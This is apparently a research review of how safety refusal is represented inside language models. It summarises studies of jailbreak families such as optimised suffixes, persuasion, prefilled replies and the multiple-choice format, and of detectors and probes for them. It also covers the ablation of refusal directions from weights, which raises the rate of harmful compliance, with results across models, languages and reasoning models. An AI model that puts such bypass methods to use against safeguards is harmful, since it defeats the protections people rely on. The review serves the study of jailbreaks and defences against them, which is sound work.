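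Ball and colleagues then tested whether one type's vector could stop another type. They collected 20 successful prompts per type and subtracted a vector from the activations at every token. Before this, all the prompts succeeded. Afterwards, the average success rate depended on which type had supplied the vector:

| Model | Least to most successful, by vector | Random vector of the same length |
|---|---:|---:|
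| Vicuna 13B | 0–13.1% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0–13.9% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0–0.4% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 0–10.7% | 71.4% |

Ball and colleagues built a vector from optimised suffixes for three models, and it stopped every jailbreak in all three. Random vectors also stopped 29 to 43 per cent of the jailbreaks, so these prompts were fairly fragile, but some of those jailbreaks failed because the replies were broken and no longer addressed the request. The jailbreak vectors usually produced a direct refusal.

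Ball and colleagues suggest that different jailbreaks may work through a similar mechanism. The vectors do appear to have something in common, but it could be the outcome alone. Suppose the first of three dimensions is the refusal signal, and a plain harmful request has the activation (3, 0, 0). Jailbreak A shifts it by (−3, 3, 0) and jailbreak B by (−3, 0, 3), where the second and third numbers reflect what each prompt is about. The cosine between the two shifts is

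$$\frac{(-3)(-3) + 3\cdot 0 + 0\cdot 3}{\sqrt{18}\,\sqrt{18}} = \frac{9}{18} = 0.5$$

which is in the middle of the range that Ball and colleagues found. Jailbreak B turns the request into (0, 0, 3). Subtracting A's vector gives (3, −3, 3), which restores the refusal signal completely. The transfer would work even if A had lowered refusal by drawing attention away from the request and B by making the request seem harmless.

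One way to check this would be to remove the refusal direction from each vector before subtracting it. If the vectors still stopped each other's jailbreaks, they would need to have something in common besides reducing refusal.

Ball and colleagues also asked whether the common mechanism is a weaker perception of harm. Effective jailbreaks did reduce perceived harm in most of the models, but the size of the reduction was not clearly related to how well a jailbreak worked. This is somewhat at odds with what Zou and colleagues found in Vicuna and what Zhao and colleagues found for suffixes. The choice of token may explain part of the difference, because the end-of-instruction marker can carry both harmfulness and refusal. To address this problem, Ball and colleagues repeated the analysis with a harmfulness vector averaged over all tokens. However, if their first vector contained some of the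 refusal signal, any successful jailbreak would seem to reduce harmfulness.

### Jailbreaks in an artificial task

Jain and colleagues also found that jailbroken inputs resemble safe ones in small models they had trained to output a null symbol for unsafe inputs. They based some of their jailbreaks on two general explanations of why jailbreaks work. In the first, a prompt asks for something safe and something unsafe at once, which puts two of the model's objectives in conflict. In the second, the unsafe request comes in a form that the model understands but that safety training did not cover. They also tested optimised inputs.

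Against a model trained with DPO, the attacks' success rates ranged from 31.5 to 97.2 per cent. Stronger attacks produced activations closer to those of safe inputs. The weight change from safety training, which responds strongly to ordinary unsafe inputs, hardly responded to the strongest attacks. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model processes a successful jailbreak as if it were safe.

That conclusion may be right for the small models, but the evidence doesn't show whether jailbreaks remove the model's representation of harmfulness or only its refusal. Jain and colleagues analysed only successful attacks, on models trained either to answer an input or to nullify it. An activation that encodes this choice will resemble that of a safe input whenever the attack works. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that, in chat models, jailbroken and harmless prompts may have similar activations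 at the end of the template simply because the model accepts both.

The measure of closeness also averages over the positions where the model generates its output, so some of the similarity may come from generating an answer, regardless of how the model processed the input. The weight-change result doesn't have this problem, because Jain and colleagues measured it at the last input token, before any output.

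In Llama 3 8B, the high detection rate for suffixes suggests that successful jailbreaks mostly don't move into the safe cluster at the end of the request.

### Probes that fail on new families

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) reports that probes could use the prompt's activations to predict, before the model had written anything, whether a jailbreak would succeed. The probes were accurate for the kinds of attack they were trained on but consistently poor for others, which suggests that jailbreaks don't all share one internal signature. The paper concludes that success depends on features specific to each attack type and model, and that these features are partly non-linear.

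The earlier example can produce both this result and Ball and colleagues', although the two seem opposed. Suppose a probe is trained on jailbreak A, whose successful attempts shift activations by (−3, 3, 0) and whose failed attempts leave them unchanged. The first and second numbers each predict success perfectly, so the probe may rely on the second. Jailbreak B never changes the second number, so such a probe will predict that all of its attempts fail. Both jailbreaks reduce refusal, but the training did not force the probe to use that reduction.

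Failure to transfer between two families of jailbreaks is weak evidence that they share no mechanism. Successful transfer is also weak evidence that they share one, since subtracting a vector can restore refusal whichever mechanism lowered it. Both results are more useful for assessing defences. A detector trained on known attacks may miss a new kind, while pushing activations towards refusal may work against many kinds but also cause over-refusal.

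### Signals earlier in the prompt

Most of these measurements come from the end of the prompt, where the jailbreak could already have affected the activations. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, looked earlier in the prompt. They used pairs of prompts that differ in one harmful word and copied activations from the harmful prompt into the harmless one, a few layers and tokens at a time, to see which copies caused a refusal.

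Copying activations at the harmful word caused refusals from the early layers onwards. Copying them at the next token had little effect in the early layers but a very strong effect in the middle layers. The effect weakened at later tokens and partly returned at the last one. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from a later release, copying activations at three layers for the token after the harmful word caused refusals in more than 60 per cent of cases at best, compared with about 30 per cent for the last token.

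Hu and colleagues call this pattern a refusal trajectory and argue that the model forms its refusal in the middle of the request. But the copied activations also carry the information that the prompt is about a bomb. If a harmless prompt receives that information early enough, later layers can use it to produce a refusal. As the researchers acknowledge, the experiment shows that these activations are enough to trigger a refusal. The result would be much the same if the activations represented only a dangerous subject.

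They then trained a detector on activations from all tokens of a prompt at once. For Llama 3.1 8B, it used layers 5 to 15. The training data contained ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, with known jailbreaks filtered out. Hu and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the harmless XSTest prompts, and compared it with simpler methods:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain harmful | Suffixes | Prefilled replies | Machine-written readable prompts | AUC on XSTest |
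|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trajectory detector | 98.3% | 85.4% | 98.8% | 100.0% | 0.948 |
| Linear probe | 93.4% | 64.2% | 87.3% | 98.8% | 0.949 |
| Fixed direction, last token | 13.3% | 0.4% | 16.9% | 18.0% | 0.902 |
| Fixed direction, average over tokens | 31.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.488 |
| Requests that didn't succeed without a detector | 96.9% | 88.3% | 39.8% | 54.4% | – |

In prefilled-reply jailbreaks, the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's answer. These words come after the whole prompt, so they can't alter any activation within it. Unsurprisingly, the trajectory detector did as well on these jailbreaks as on plain requests.

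The last row of the table shows that only 11.7 per cent of the suffix prompts succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B, while the trajectory detector missed 14.6 per cent. If both rates describe the same prompts, the detector could have missed every successful one, so its score of 85.4 per cent doesn't establish that the signal survives suffixes that work. The evidence from Mistral 7B is much stronger. Suffixes succeeded there 55.4 per cent of the time and the detector missed only 3.5 per cent, so it must have caught at least 94 per cent of the successful ones. On the same assumption, it caught every successful machine-written prompt in Llama 3.1 8B and about 98 per cent or more of the successful prefilled replies.

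The other columns cast doubt on Hu and colleagues' view that suffixes suppress the refusal signal at the last token, which they infer from the fixed direction's near-total failure there. The same method caught only 13.3 per cent of plain harmful requests, though the model refused almost all of them. Since the model predicts the first word of its reply from the last token, information about the refusal must have been present at that token by the last layer. The method missed it, perhaps because the harmless XSTest questions sound alarming and pushed the threshold too high. Arditi and colleagues' measurements in Qwen 1.8B remain better evidence that a suffix lowers the signal at the last token.

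Hu and colleagues also interpret the trajectory detector's success as proof that jailbreaks leave the "intent" to refuse in place. But they trained the detector with the labels "harmful" and "harmless", so it may have learned to recognise harm instead. If so, the results agree with those of Zhao and colleagues and extend the finding to another family and to tokens within the request.

The architectural guarantee covers text after the request but not a template before it. It also doesn't apply to persuasion, which changes the wording of the request itself. Hu and colleagues add that their detector depends on the model recognising the harm. If a request is in a code the model can't decode, there may be no signal to detect.

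### When a detector learns the shape of a prompt

The fourth row of the table is a reason for caution about all such detectors. Averaging over tokens flagged every jailbreak in all three families, but it missed more than two thirds of the plain harmful requests and separated harmful from harmless questions on XSTest no better than chance. It must have been responding to something else that the jailbroken prompts had in common, perhaps their length or unusual wording.

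Devbunova (2026) found a related problem in probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. According to *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026), probes trained on benchmark and chat prompts mainly tracked the format of a benchmark question. That work is not about harm, but a probe trained on plain harmful requests and harmless chat could also track the format of the prompts instead of their harmfulness.

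Averaging across tokens can also hide a real signal. Hu and colleagues' trajectory detector normally keeps the strongest response at any token. When they averaged the responses instead, its detection rate for readable machine-written prompts in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 100 per cent to zero, even after they recalibrated the threshold. The signal presumably appears at only a few tokens, so averaging over a long prompt dilutes it. A low average score for a long template is therefore not good evidence that the model has stopped registering harm.

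### Refusal and multiple-choice questions

Prompts can also lower refusal without being designed as attacks. Epifantsev and colleagues removed the answer options from WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and asked Llama 3.1 8B each open-ended version ten times. The model often refused some of the open-ended questions, but it answered nearly all the multiple-choice versions with a letter.

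The researchers extracted a refusal direction from a separate set of prompts and measured the cosine similarity between it and the model's activations at layer 11, at the end-of-turn marker. For questions the model refused in most open-ended attempts, the similarity was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open-ended version and about 0.035 in the multiple-choice version. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03 and ordinary harmful ones 0.34. The multiple-choice format therefore removed most of a signal that was already weak compared with the signal for plainly harmful requests.

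In the multiple-choice versions, layer-by-layer estimates of the model's next word show that the correct letter becomes likely at layers 15 to 18. In the open-ended versions, the opening word of a refusal becomes likely gradually from about layer 11. The instruction to reply with only a letter had the largest effect, cutting the probability that the reply opened with "I", as the model's refusals do, from about 50 to 5 per cent. Telling the model only that it faced a multiple-choice question had a much smaller effect.

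Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing a letter competes with refusal inside the network. To test this causally, they zeroed the ten heads that contribute most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 77 to about 65 per cent, and the probability of "I" rose from under 1 to about 5 per cent. Zeroing ten random heads in the same layers had little effect.

The probability of "I" could have risen only because probabilities must add up to one. Suppose the four answer letters together start at 97 per cent, "I" at 0.75 per cent and all other words at 2.25 per cent. If zeroing the heads lowers the letters to 80 per cent and the rest keep their proportions, "I" rises to 5 per cent without any change in the refusal signal. Zeroing random heads as a control can't rule this out, because those heads don't write the answer letters. Comparing "I" with the other non-letter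 words would show whether refusal itself had recovered.

The measurement at layer 11 is better evidence because it comes before the model selects a letter. But Epifantsev and colleagues measured only a refusal direction, so Llama 3.1 8B may still represent the question as hazardous. In Qwen3 8B, the drop was much smaller and was measured on only 67 refused questions, and zeroing the letter heads did not restore refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues therefore limit their causal claim to Llama.

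### Comparing the families

The evidence is uneven, and for several families none of it comes from Llama 3 8B:

| Family | Refusal signal near the reply | Harmfulness signal | Evidence from Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffixes | Falls in Qwen 1.8B | Usually survives | Detector flags 91.0%; the attention shift is untested |
| Persuasion | Presumably falls, since the model complies | Sometimes falls | Detector flags 65.0%; softened requests may explain some misses |
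| Templates | Generally falls | Survives in the Llama models, less often in Qwen2 | Detector flags 100%; no check with harmless requests in the same templates |
| Prefilled replies | Not measured separately | Unchanged within the prompt | None |
| Multiple-choice format | Falls in Llama 3.1 8B | Not measured | None |
| Unfamiliar forms or codes | Falls in a toy model | May never arise | None |

A weaker refusal signal is the best candidate for a feature that most jailbreak families share. But a successful jailbreak weakens refusal almost by definition, so finding this feature in every family wouldn't show that they all work the same way. Prefilled replies may be an exception, because the model could be on course to refuse until it processes the opening words that the attacker wrote for its reply.

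The jailbreak families differ more in what happens before that point. With suffixes, the model seems to register the harm but not use that information, while persuasion more often prevents the model from registering it. For Llama 3 8B, the evidence for both claims comes mainly from one detector and the jailbreaks that happened to succeed against the model. A fairer comparison would apply each family to the same set of harmful and harmless requests and measure both signals at every token.

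Restoring the signals one at a time would then test their roles. If suffixes work by drawing attention away from the request, few heads would attend to the harmfulness signal there, so strengthening it should do little to restore refusal, while adding the refusal direction at the end of the template should do a lot. For persuasive prompts that the model represents as harmless, strengthening the harmfulness signal at the request should be enough to restore refusal.

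## Replications in other models, languages and reasoning models

Most of the evidence so far comes from Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and a handful of other models of about that size. A finding about where refusal sits could carry over to another model in three ways: the other model may also have a direction that controls refusal, that direction may lie at a similar depth, and the same components may write it. Each of these needs separate evidence. For example, if ablating a direction stops refusals in a new model, the model has a controlling direction, but it could form a quarter or three quarters of the way through the network.

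### A controlling direction in thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues found a controlling direction in all thirteen chat models they tried. The models come from five families and have between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The control is not equally strong everywhere, though. The team removed the direction from the weights of six models and tested them on HarmBench, with and without each model's default system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request):

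| Edited model | Attack success with system prompt | Without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, whereas Qwen's only describes it as a helpful assistant. With the Llama 2 system prompt, the edited Llama 2 70B rarely complied with harmful requests, even though its weights could no longer write to the refusal direction. The prompt's instructions must have restored most of the refusals without using that direction.

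The wording of the prompt doesn't fully explain this. When the team gave Llama 2's prompt to the edited Qwen 7B and 14B, attack success fell only to 75.5 and 78.0 per cent. Llama 2 seems to respond more strongly to system prompts in general. Across twelve prompts, attack success averaged 30.0 per cent for the edited Llama 2 7B (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7 per cent for Qwen 7B (standard deviation 5.9 points). The comparison did not include Llama 3 8B, so a cautious system prompt might restore its refusals too.

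### Relative depth

Models have different numbers of layers, so a fair comparison divides the selected layer by the total. These are the results for all thirteen models, with layers counted from zero:

| Model | Selected layer / total | Relative depth | Induce score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 70B | 21/80 | 0.26 | 5.191 |
| Llama 3 70B | 25/80 | 0.31 | 0.126 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12/32 | 0.38 | 7.681 |
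| Llama 2 7B | 14/32 | 0.44 | 5.941 |
| Gemma 7B | 14/28 | 0.50 | 6.851 |
| Qwen 7B | 17/32 | 0.53 | 1.107 |
| Gemma 2B | 10/18 | 0.56 | 6.709 |
| Qwen 14B | 23/40 | 0.58 | 1.606 |
| Yi 34B | 37/60 | 0.62 | 1.865 |
| Yi 6B | 20/32 | 0.63 | 1.968 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 15/24 | 0.63 | 1.641 |
| Llama 2 13B | 26/40 | 0.65 | 2.794 |
| Qwen 72B | 62/80 | 0.78 | 1.885 |

The median relative depth is 0.56, so Llama 3 8B's direction comes from an unusually early layer. Model size doesn't predict depth, since in Llama 2 the relative depth rises from 0.44 to 0.65 and then falls to 0.26 as the models get larger. Model family isn't a reliable guide either, because Llama models have the four earliest directions and also the second latest.

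Some of this spread may come from the selection rule, which excludes the last fifth of the layers. In Qwen 72B, the rule selected layer 62, and the last eligible layer is 63. Without the cut-off, it might have selected a later one.

Llama 3 70B's direction barely met another of the rule's conditions, an induce score above zero. It scored 0.126, which corresponds to a 53 per cent chance that a typical reply opens like a refusal, compared with 99.95 per cent for Llama 3 8B. The validation set had only 32 harmless prompts, so a slightly different sample could have disqualified the 70B model's direction and moved the selection to another layer. That direction's depth of 0.31 is therefore poor evidence that refusal is located about a third of the way through both Llama 3 models.

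### Choosing the direction another way

A different selection rule helps to show how much the depths depend on the method. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, used the same kind of candidate vectors but ignored the words of the reply. They measured whether each candidate makes harmless prompts resemble harmful ones internally, and the reverse:

$$\text{score} = \cos(\bar{a}_{+},\ \bar{b}) + \cos(\bar{a},\ \bar{b}_{-})$$

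Here *a* is the average activation for harmless prompts and *b* the average for harmful ones. The plus sign means the candidate has been added, and the minus sign means it has been ablated. A perfect candidate would score 2. They took these activations at the first token of the reply, using only the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless prompts differ most in angle.

They also tried two ways of applying a direction. Linear ablation sets the component along the direction to zero at every layer. Affine editing, which Marshall and colleagues proposed in 2024, sets it to its average value on harmless prompts, and does so at a single layer. These are the selected layers and tokens:

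| Model | Rule based on reply words | Similarity rule, linear | Similarity rule, affine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12, −5 | 11, −1 | 12, −1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11, −5 | 10, −5 | 14, −2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25, −5 | 25, −5 | 32, −1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15, −1 | 15, −1 | 19, −4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50, −3 | 49, −3 | 57, −1 |
| Gemma 7B | 14, −1 | 14, −4 | 18, −1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23, −1 | 23, −2 | 24, −2 |
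| Gemma 2 27B | None found | 0, −4 | 21, −2 |

Except in Gemma 2 27B, the two rules choose layers no more than one apart when the intervention is linear. Scoring candidates by refusal words therefore does not fully explain the differences in depth between models, although both rules exclude the last fifth of the layers. The choice of token is less stable. For Llama 3 8B, only the original rule selected the end-of-turn marker. The methods put this model's best layer between 11 and 15, including an earlier manual choice of layer 15 for affine editing.

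The same rule can select different layers in the same model. Using Arditi and colleagues' procedure on Gemma 2 9B, Siu and colleagues got layer 23 and Chhabra and colleagues got layer 31. The eight-layer difference between these runs on the original model makes the ten-layer shift that Chhabra and colleagues saw after medical fine-tuning less striking.

Affine editing also provides evidence on whether refusal is redundant across layers. The layer-skipping replication couldn't settle this because it kept ablating the direction at later layers. Siu and colleagues describe affine editing as changing only one layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, editing layer 14 gave an attack success rate of 84 per cent, compared with about 62 per cent for linear ablation at every layer. Later layers evidently didn't rebuild enough of the signal to restore refusal on most prompts. The two interventions used different directions,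 so the gap between their success rates isn't informative, but the 84 per cent is hard to reconcile with many later layers each detecting harm independently. Refusal may be more redundant in Qwen2.5 72B, where affine editing gave 57 per cent and linear ablation 88 per cent.

Intervening only once may also explain why the affine version usually selects a later layer. If layers after the edited one add to the refusal signal, the edit removes only part of it.

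Affine editing towards refusal made Llama 3.1 8B refuse 98 per cent of harmless prompts, but Llama 3.1 70B only 30 per cent. Llama 3 70B also had a low induce score. Together, these results suggest that a direction in a large model can be important for refusal without being enough to cause it.

Gemma 2 27B is the clearest failure. The original rule found no acceptable direction, and linear ablation of the direction chosen by the similarity rule had no effect. Affine editing gave an attack success rate of 53 per cent, although the paper's discussion of limitations describes ablation as failing there too. The model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts point in almost the same direction, which may make it hard to extract a good difference vector.

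### When a model refuses everything

Siu and colleagues also used the system prompt to tell six models to refuse every request, including harmless ones. A rule based on refusal words can't select anything in this setting, because harmful and harmless prompts get the same reply. The similarity rule still gave the same layer and token as before in ten of twelve cases when the instruction applied only to the validation prompts.

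The more revealing version also applied the instruction to the training prompts. The model then refused both the harmful and the harmless ones, so the difference between their average activations can't be a simple contrast between refusing and complying. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the resulting direction still gave an attack success rate of 84 per cent on ordinary prompts. This is some evidence that the controlling direction carries information about harm, though the refusal signal might also be stronger for a harmful request than for a harmless one refused on instruction. The result doesn't hold generally, since attack success in Qwen2.5 72B dropped from about 88 to 17 per cent.

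A model can also have a refusal direction that it rarely uses. Adding a refusal direction to several models with weakened refusal, including two that hobbyists had trained to be uncensored, lowered attack success by 10 to 20 per cent. Adding two or three times as much sometimes reversed the gain, so more of the direction does not always mean more refusal.

### Small Llama models

The main exceptions to a single controlling direction come from informal work. *Refusal Structure Across Models* compared seven models by the highest compliance that ablating any one layer's direction produced:

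| Model | Highest average compliance |
|---|---:|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 96% |
| Qwen 1.8B | 90% |
| Gemma 2B | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% |
| Phi-3 mini | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15% |

Three models with about two billion parameters or fewer are at the top of the table, so small size alone can't be the reason. The author suggests that refusal in the small Llama models occupies several dimensions. In Llama 3.2 1B, each layer's direction resembles only those of nearby layers, whereas in Llama 3.1 8B the directions stabilise in the second half of the network.

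To test this, the author ablated the directions from several layers together, using 500 prompts. In the 1B model, average compliance rose from 25 per cent with one direction to 37 per cent with three, then fell to 30 per cent with five. In the 3B model, it rose from 26 to 34 to 37 per cent across the same steps. Removing more than one direction therefore increased compliance, but most refusals remained. This is evidence against refusal lying in a single direction, but it is not good evidence that refusal lies in a three- or five-dimensional space.

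The author took every vector from the last template token. In the larger Llama 3 and 3.1 models, the word-based rule selects the end-of-turn marker, so a search over all five tokens might have found a better direction in the small ones. The signal could also be one-dimensional at each layer but change direction between layers. If the directions at two layers have a cosine of 0.5, ablating one removes only a quarter of the other's squared length. Ablating each layer's own direction at that layer would test this. The project is also unreviewed and uses a language model to score compliance as 0, 0.5 or 1, so its exact percentages deserve little weight.

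### Transfer between languages

If a refusal direction represents something more general than English wording, it should also work in other languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated the usual prompt sets into 13 languages and tested several model families on 572 harmful requests per language. They translated the replies back into English and used the WildGuard classifier to label each one as a refusal or not.

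Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9 per cent of the requests in English, 3.5 per cent in German, 29.2 per cent in Korean and 82.9 per cent in Yoruba. Ablating the English direction greatly increased compliance in the languages where the model usually refuses. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90 per cent. Wang and colleagues call a language "safety-aligned" if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it, and conclude that directions transfer freely among such languages.

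In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal directions from different languages were most alike around layer 12, close to where researchers usually find the English one. Some of this similarity may reflect shared topics, since the prompts were translations of each other. But shared topics can't easily explain why ablating a direction derived from German prompts stops refusals in Chinese.

Models may comply more in other languages because they separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly. Wang and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score. If *d*₁ is an activation's average distance from others in its own group and *d*₂ its average distance from the other group, its score is

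$$s = \frac{d_2 - d_1}{\max(d_1, d_2)}$$

A score near 1 means the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba. These scores are a problem for the explanation, because the model refuses almost everything in German and very little in Yoruba, even though Yoruba has the higher score. Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to harmful prompts that form a compact but poorly separated group, so the score isn't a reliable measure of what they want to explain.

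### Languages with little training data

Yoruba was the only language in that study with very few digital resources. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5 14B. These are the shares of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse after ablation of each language's direction:

| Direction ablated | English requests | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
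|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The model already answers most requests in Bashkir and Tajik, which leaves little room for an increase. Ivanova therefore divides each change by the largest increase possible:

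$$\Delta = \frac{\text{compliance after} - \text{compliance before}}{1 - \text{compliance before}}$$

For the English direction on Bashkir requests, this gives (0.977 − 0.879)/(1 − 0.879), or 0.81. Ablating Bashkir's own direction gives −1.30, so the model refused more than before. The Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7 to 71.9 per cent, a Δ of 0.63, so Ivanova's conclusion that directions from Bashkir and Tajik have little or no effect on any language is too strong for Tajik.

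Ablating the English direction removed most of the few refusals in Bashkir and Tajik, so these refusals seem to depend on the same signal as English ones. Adding the English direction cut compliance in these languages to just over 40 per cent, so the model can refuse in Bashkir, but Bashkir requests rarely trigger the signal. A difference-in-means vector from those requests would then contain very little of the refusal direction, which would explain why ablating that vector has so little effect in other languages.

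These results also weaken the claim about depth. At layer 30, where the English direction was taken from, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to it. The two were most similar at layers 35 to 40, while the Tajik direction best matched the English one at layers 20 to 25. Such peaks may be unreliable when the underlying difference is weak. The experiment also used only one model, relied on machine translations that no native speaker had checked, and would count a confused reply to a poorly understood request as compliance.

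### A chain of thought before the reply

Llama 3 8B begins its reply straight after the template, so whether it opens with a refusal depends on what it has computed by then. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, which could determine later whether it refuses. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied this in four open models. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, is a Llama 3.1 8B model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the output of its much larger reasoning model.

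For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five chains of thought and then five replies from each chain. They scored the replies from 0 to 1 for compliance and compared the spread of scores across all replies with the spread among replies that shared a chain. If every reply after one chain scored 0 and every reply after another scored 1, the standard deviation would be 0.5 overall but zero within each chain, so the chain would account for the whole difference. Fixing the chain substantially reduced the spread in all four models. In GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003.

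This limits what researchers can learn from activations at the template tokens. These activations are the same whichever chain of thought the model then writes, because tokens can't attend to later ones. Where different chains lead to different outcomes, the activations can at most indicate how likely the model is to refuse. The rest of the decision must happen at tokens in the chain.

To find out where in the chain of thought the outcome was determined, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut chains off after each sentence and had the model complete each shortened chain ten times. They used 32 prompts per model for which the chain largely determined the outcome, so the results don't describe ordinary refusals. In the DeepSeek Llama model, the first sentence often determined the outcome. On one harmful request, a chain that opened by treating the question as the model's own puzzle led to an average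 compliance score of 0.98, while one that opened by noting that someone else was asking led to 0.00. The same openings had similar effects in a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the same teacher model's output. In GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome was determined more gradually.

They also looked for a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on prompts the model answered from the average on prompts it refused. They tried averaging over the end of the prompt and over the whole chain of thought. Ablating the direction increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30 per cent of their original value.

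Yamaguchi and colleagues infer that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models. They may be right, but their method also differed from the one that worked in chat models, which contrasts harmful with harmless prompts at a single token. Averaging over a whole chain of thought may have diluted the signal, as averaging over a long prompt can. Extracting the direction from the sentence that settles whether the model refuses would be a better test.

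### Do the same components write the direction?

There is very little evidence on whether refusal is localised similarly in other models. Each model's heads acquire their roles during its own training, so individual heads can't be matched between unrelated models. Comparisons across families can only test whether components of the same kind, at a similar relative depth, do the same job. Arditi and colleagues ranked heads by their contribution to the refusal direction only in Qwen 1.8B. The attribution studies found broadly similar kinds of head in several models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, but they also found differences. Neurons that respond to harm sit relatively later in Qwen2.5 7B than in Llama 3.1 8B, and the heads that detect harmful words explained far less of the refusal signal in Llama 3 8B than in the other models tested.

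Comparisons within one model would be more exact. Researchers could rank all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B on English requests, then check whether the same heads rank highest on German translations of those requests. The DeepSeek version of the model has the same layout, so they could also check whether those heads still write the refusal signal during a chain of thought.

For the cells marked "no result found" below, someone may still have run the test:

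| Compared across | A controlling direction exists | It lies at a similar depth | Similar components write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model families | Yes in most; linear ablation fails in Gemma 2 27B, and a system prompt restores many refusals in Llama 2 | No; relative depth runs from 0.26 to 0.78 | Partly, among models of 4 to 8 billion parameters |
| Model sizes | Yes from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters; doubtful in Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, on informal evidence | No consistent trend with size | No result found |
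| Languages | Yes where the model usually refuses; directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik transfer poorly | Yes in Llama 3.1 8B; apparently not for Bashkir and Tajik in Qwen2.5 14B | No result found |
| Reasoning models | Partly; ablation is less reliable and costs more ability | No result found | No result found |
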